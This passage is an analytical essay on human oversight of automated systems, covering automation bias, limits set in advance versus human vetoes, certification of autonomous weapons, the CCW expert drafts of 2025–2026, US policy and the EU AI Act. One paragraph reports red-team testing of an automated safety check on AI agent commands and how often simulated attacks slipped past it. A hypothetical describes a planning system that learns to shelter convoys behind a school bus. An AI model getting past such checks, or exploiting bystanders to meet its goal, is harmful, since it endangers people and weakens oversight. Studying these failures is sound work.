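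A useful test is whether the person would still accept the influence after learning about it. Learning that the system recommends the northern road because engineers inspected its bridge yesterday gives the officer a better reason to approve it. If she learns that the system chose the photograph because it makes her say yes, she will probably want to ignore the photograph, and she could fairly disown her earlier approvals, as with the screen that favoured toll roads. But if she then leaves the photograph on her screen because she likes it, she has taken responsibility for its effect on her.

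The test works less well for the influence that concerns Schwarz. An officer who is told that the system has taught her to think about convoys in terms of minutes saved may accept this and see nothing wrong with it, because she now thinks that way. Most education also leads people to approve of how it has shaped them, so her agreement doesn't by itself show that someone has manipulated her. It matters more whether she can still recognise a reason that the system leaves out. Her judgement is probably still her own if a driver tells her about the wedding and she sees at once why it matters, but we have some reason to doubt it if she asks how many minutes of delay the wedding will cause.

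### Remedies that researchers have tried

The Israeli experiment tested explanations as a remedy. When participants received more detailed information about a target, their trust in the system no longer differed from their trust in human officers. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted on Schneier on Security, explanations also led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

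Closing the gap means that soldiers became relatively more willing to approve the machine's targets. Whether this is an improvement or a danger depends on whether those targets are as good as the human ones. The published summaries do not report whether explanations helped anyone catch a bad target. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. It also suggests that designs work best when they make people verify an answer for themselves. For the convoy, a line reading "safe because the bridge is strong" might do harm, but a dated photograph of the bridge would give the officer something to check.

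Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they were less prone to automation bias than the civilians. But cadets differ from other students in many ways, and they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the study does not show that the training reduced the bias. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military today. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) drew on accidents with Teslas, airliners and air defence systems to recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training.

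A more accurate machine should leave fewer mistakes to catch, but it may also make people worse at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Greater accuracy can still make the drivers safer, even when the officer's veto stops nothing. If a better planning system made 3 bad proposals in 1,000 and she missed all of them, 3 would get through, compared with 24 in the earlier example.

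The remedy with the largest measured effect reduces the human's role. Anthropic's automated check reviews each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and it worked equally well however long a session lasted. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to attack the check. After Anthropic strengthened it, the check missed 7 per cent of Apollo's simulated attacks, down from 12 per cent. If the check blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session, it returns decisions to the user.

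Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and the advice could be sound even though its own testers missed more than 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers had to find one bad command among dozens of routine ones, in a project that was not theirs. Someone who gets two requests a day, both about a system she is responsible for, may read them properly, but these studies did not test that. The relief organisation could test it by having software clear the routine routes for half its officers, sending them only the doubtful ones, and planting the same routes over cracked bridges in both groups' work.

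## Whether limits set in advance can replace or complete a veto

The testers who approved dangerous commands saw them one at a time, among dozens of harmless ones. By contrast, someone who sets limits before a system runs can spend a week on a rule, ask colleagues to check it, and then rely on software to apply it to every proposal. If the relief organisation forbids its planning system from using bridges that nobody has inspected for a year, the rule works as well on the fiftieth route of the day as on the first.

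Whoever sets a limit in advance has to write it before knowing what will happen on the day it applies. A rule written in January will not keep trucks away from a wedding in June unless its author thought of weddings. Limits can therefore replace a veto only if people can state the relevant reasons beforehand. If some reasons become known only on the day, someone must still be able to act on them.

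### Deciding before the weapon leaves

Asaro wants a human decision on each use of force. Roorda thinks earlier decisions can be enough, and he bases this on how armed forces choose targets. NATO's procedure, which he took as his model, has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. The staff find and investigate targets that would serve those objectives.
3. They work out which weapons could achieve the desired effect and what harm each might do to civilians.
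4. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces.
5. The assigned unit plans its mission and carries it out.
6. The staff assess the results.

An autonomous weapon takes over only part of the fifth phase. By then, humans have decided what the attack is for, which kinds of target would serve that purpose and whether this weapon is suitable. If the staff cannot establish that the weapon will distinguish soldiers from civilians in a particular town, they have to choose another weapon or restrict where and when this one operates.

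Unlike the convoy officer's reasons, the commander's reasons in this procedure come before the machine's choice and shape it. In Pettit's terms, she is closer to an author than to an editor. But she gives up knowledge of the particular attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The commander has allowed the weapon to destroy military lorries in a certain valley without deciding that it should destroy any particular one.

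Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda about the timing but doubt that a commander learns enough about the weapon from the procedure. In the third phase, the staff must estimate the weapon's effects, but the procedure does not ensure that they can. They can look up the blast radius of a conventional bomb, but they may have no equivalent data on how a learned image classifier behaves when smoke from burning stubble drifts across the road.

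Even correct information about a target area goes out of date. Suppose a commander establishes at five in the morning that an industrial estate is empty except for enemy vehicles. If the weapon is still searching the estate at nine, workers will have arrived for the day shift. With a time limit that switches it off at seven, the weapon acts only while the commander's information is still good. Limits on area work in much the same way, since a commander can investigate one estate more thoroughly than a whole district.

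### What limits achieve with nobody watching

Limits also cap the damage when a weapon makes mistakes. If a weapon misidentifies 3 per cent of its targets and could attack 200 times in a day, it would make 6 wrong attacks on average. An operator with an override who catches one mistake in five would reduce this to 4.8. A limit of five attacks would reduce it to 0.15 without an operator, and to 0.12 with one.

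The limit comes out ahead because the comparison leaves out what the army loses by giving up 195 attacks, most of them on correctly identified targets. The averages also don't show that mistakes can cluster. If the weapon mistakes school buses for military transports and the commander sends it to a street beside a bus depot, all five attacks the limit allows may be on school buses. An operator who recognised the first bus could save the other four, so here the override adds a good deal to the limit.

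### Certifying the weapon instead of each attack

Someone who sets limits needs to know how the weapon behaves within them. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that governments should worry less about meaningful human control and more about meaningful human certification. Humans would still make the strategic decision that a target is legitimate, but an autonomous weapon could be used to attack it only after rigorous testing had shown that the weapon performs at least as well as people do. Cummings doubts that a human at the controls is much of a safeguard, because tired and hurried people misidentify targets too.

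Certification would supply some of the knowledge that Roorda's commander lacks, but it requires extensive testing. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 299 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. They need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. If engineers then retrain the software, the testers may have to start again.

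These figures hold only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. The classifier that detected snow would have passed any number of trials in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Certification and limits on use therefore depend on each other, because a certificate has to specify the conditions it covers and a commander has to stay within them.

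Certification also sets a standard only for accuracy. A weapon that identifies enemy soldiers better than any human would pass, even if it attacks a soldier whom a human would have spared. Cummings could reply that the humans who chose the target have already considered whether to spare anyone. This reply is more convincing when the weapon attacks a munitions factory than when it attacks a man it finds on the way to the factory.

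### Four properties for designers

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into advice that engineers could use. In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), they propose that a system of humans and AI under meaningful human control should have four properties:

1. It has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
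2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the task, of each other and of their surroundings.
3. The responsibility people bear is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and what humans do who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Engineers of automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car can drive safely, such as a dry motorway in daylight. The moral version narrows this to conditions in which it is also acceptable to let the system act. A planning system might be able to route trucks through a refugee camp without an accident, but the relief organisation could still exclude camps from the system's domain because armed men may follow the trucks in.

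The second property matters for the convoy officer's veto. If the system represents a road as a distance and a surface, while she thinks of it as the street where a clinic stands, she may approve a route without realising that the system did not account for the clinic. The fourth property requires the organisation to keep a record linking a route to her approval and to the people who chose how the system scores routes.

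These properties do not favour limits over vetoes, because the first is a limit set in advance, while the third and fourth may call for someone who can intervene during use. Designers can use the properties to test any combination of the two. The hardest part is the boundary in the first property, because the system or someone supervising it has to notice when conditions have left the domain. A car can measure darkness with a light sensor, but a planning system has no sensor for funerals, so a rule against disturbing them will fail unless somebody reports the funeral.

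### Options that nobody foresaw

Limits set in advance can also fail when a learned system produces options that its designers never considered. Suppose the planning system's two years of records show that trucks travelling close behind a school bus were almost never attacked. The system begins to propose departures at 7.40 in the morning, which put the convoy behind the bus. The route breaks no rule, because it avoids crowded villages and ambush valleys and engineers have inspected all its bridges. But the armed group holds its fire because of the children, so the convoy would be using them as a shield.

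The officer would refuse the route if she knew this. Her screen shows only a road and a time, and both look fine, so she doesn't veto it. The limits don't exclude it either, because the people who set them didn't foresee the problem. The system therefore chooses among the permitted routes based on whatever it learned from the records, and no human gave it that reason for preferring 7.40.

A broader rule might help, such as one forbidding any route that increases the danger to bystanders. This would plainly cover the bus. But the system cannot apply the rule until someone translates it into data, perhaps as a minimum distance from other vehicles, and that person has to think of vehicles that carry children. Alternatively, the organisation could list what the system may do, such as send trucks on forty surveyed roads between nine and eleven. This would avoid the buses, which finish their rounds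 by nine, but it would also rule out most of the good routes that nobody had foreseen, such as a disused railway embankment that stays dry when the roads flood.

Another possibility is to send the officer only proposals unlike those that humans have approved before, along with the records that were decisive. After two years of departures at ten, the proposal to leave at 7.40 would reach her with a note that convoys on this road were safer at that hour. She might ask a driver why, and the driver would tell her about the bus. This is probably the best case for combining the two kinds of control, since she would focus on cases that the people who set the limits had not considered. But the software would have to recognise a new kind of proposal, and it could miss one that develops slowly. If departures moved five minutes earlier each week, no single change might look unusual.

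### The UN experts' draft of December 2025

States that belong to the CCW, the UN treaty on certain conventional weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which relies heavily on limits set in advance. According to Digital Watch, the group already asked states in its 2023 report to restrict the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

The fullest statement of this approach is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December on which the group had provisionally found consensus. Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it through measures that include:

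- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
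- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

A weapon can apply most of these limits itself, because it can count engagements, read a clock and check its position. A limit on the types of target it may attack is harder to apply, because it works only as well as the weapon recognises targets.

The draft requires less human intervention than the phrase "judgement and control" suggests. It joins deactivation and the automatic mechanisms with "and/or", so a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour could satisfy this measure even if no human could stop it sooner. The draft therefore does not require a human override or approval of each attack. The ban on changing mission parameters also does not address the school bus problem, because a system can find a new way to pursue its goal without changing those parameters.

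An earlier version, from November 2024, was stricter in one respect. According to Digital Watch, it included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the December 2025 draft, the prohibitions concern weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and attacks on civilians, while states "should" ensure human control.

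The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon that can be switched between requiring approval and attacking independently would therefore seem to count even while it is set to require approval. A program that only recommends targets, as Lavender reportedly did, would not seem to count if humans carry out the attack by other means. The definition leaves out a case that matters for vetoes, in which a machine proposes every target and a hurried officer approves each one.

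The experts' draft asks states to give operators understandable interfaces and training, to test weapons in realistic simulations and to reduce automation bias as much as possible. But these measures apply only to weapons that meet the draft's definition, so an army can follow them without doing the same for its recommendation software.

### The report adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report in a session that ran from 4 September 2026 into the early hours of the next day. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed. The report is not a treaty, and the states adopted it without deciding whether any future instrument should be binding.

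The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records why the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped a paragraph that told states not to manufacture or acquire weapons they could not use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

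Human Rights Watch lists further losses in the final version and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The table compares Human Rights Watch's account of the final report with the wording of the December draft.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Final report, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Law that humans must ensure compliance with | International law, "in particular" the law of war | The law of war only |
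| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them due regard | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No reference | No reference, after removal of wording in a later draft |

The last row has a longer history. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, notes that participants in a January consultation regretted the absence of earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. The wording returned in the summer. On 2 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control. The references were removed again within three days.

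The operational limits seem to have remained in the adopted text. A few days before adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph with restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, along with human control over changes to targets and missions and the ability to deactivate a weapon. It does not list these among the later cuts. Hours before adoption, Türkiye was still stating for the record how it understood the part about mission parameters.

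The loss of ethical considerations matters because tracking concerns moral reasons, and the law captures only some of them. Orwell's half-dressed soldier was a lawful target, so a commander who considers only the law of war when setting limits could allow an attack on such a man. She can still set stricter limits, but the report no longer gives her superiors a reason to ask whether she did.

The loss of design from the rules may be more serious. A commander can narrow the area and shorten the mission, but engineers decided years earlier what the weapon recognises and how it ranks its targets. If the rules concern only use, those engineers have less reason to consider them. The report still provides for measures across a weapon's life cycle, which may reduce this problem. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following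 week, In den Bosch describes these measures as based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

That requirement also preserves part of what the last row of the table lists as lost. A commander can predict that a weapon will attack only vehicles in one valley before noon, even if she cannot explain why it picked the third vehicle and left the fourth. She needs the prediction to set limits. The explanation and a traceable record become important after a mistake, when investigators want to know whether the fault lay with her limits, the training data or the test programme. Without such a record, they are likely to blame her.

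States also disagreed about what their agreement meant. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the later meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide its form and methods. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. If Russia's view prevails, a state could meet the demand for control by requiring approval, by allowing an override or by setting a time limit alone.

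In den Bosch settled one question about who chooses the target. He distinguished a group of targets that the planners of an attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the system decides what to attack. A weapon given a category still falls within the definition, because a commander who enters "tanks" has set a limit but the weapon selects the targets.

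### Two more years

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted the conference to grant a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

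But the conference runs on consensus, so a majority was not enough. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". States agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

The group of experts now has two years to do so and to recommend the instrument's legal status, which could include a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had missed the opportunity for an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

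The law of war continues to apply in the meantime, but states have no agreed rule on how many of the judgments it requires a human must make personally, or when. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a post on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog, says the war in Ukraine has left the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead", while commanders remain responsible for their operations. This may fairly describe what armies do, but it does not show that approval had no value, since armies at war give up many safeguards they would rather have kept.

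### Judgment in US policy

The United States has long preferred the term "human judgment." Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the United States objected to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because the term was new and the law of war contained no such requirement.

US policy on autonomous weapons is set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Congressional Research Service has explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive is therefore closer to Roorda's view than to Asaro's.

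One rule for weapons combines limits set in advance with later input from the operator. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or consult the operator before it continues. This operator has fewer decisions to make than one who approves every target. But if the weapon selects the wrong target within the permitted area and time, the rule does not require it to consult her.

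The directive also places a veto much earlier. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, though there are exceptions, including some defensive weapons under human supervision. These officials can refuse an entire type of weapon. Unlike an operator, they have months to study test results, but they know nothing about the specific place where someone will use the weapon.

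### Overriding an output under European law

The European Union's AI Act contains perhaps the most detailed civilian rule on vetoes, though it does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it.

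These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *The National Law Review* describes the amending law in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The power not to use the system goes beyond a bare veto. It would let the convoy officer put the software aside and plan the route herself, provided she still had maps and someone who knew the roads. The power to reverse an output also helps Herbert, the manager whose system recommended rejecting April, because he can look at her application and invite her to an interview.

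Herbert's veto would help April less if the system had shown him only the ten applicants it ranked highest out of four hundred. He could reject any of the ten, but if April were not among them, he would have no particular reason to think of her. To oversee the ranking, he would need to see some of the people it left out, perhaps a random twenty each month. Article 14 does not specify such a sample, but one could argue that its general requirement of effective oversight calls for one.

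In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how a proposal relates to a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about the score. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

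The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The judges noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. They also feared a gap in legal protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision, since the bank usually could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

This is Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, here with legal consequences. The bank had the right to decide, but the agency's number largely determined the result. The ruling concerns personal data and would not cover a convoy. Its reasoning is still relevant to the officer, because it is based on how much the outcome depends on the machine's output rather than on who signed the decision.

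The test applies equally to a careless bank and to one that draws strongly on a score because it has checked the score carefully and found it reliable. This is odd but seems acceptable, because the ruling doesn't blame the bank for relying on the score. It lets the person who was refused a loan question the agency, which knows how it calculated the score, while the clerk who turned her down probably doesn't.
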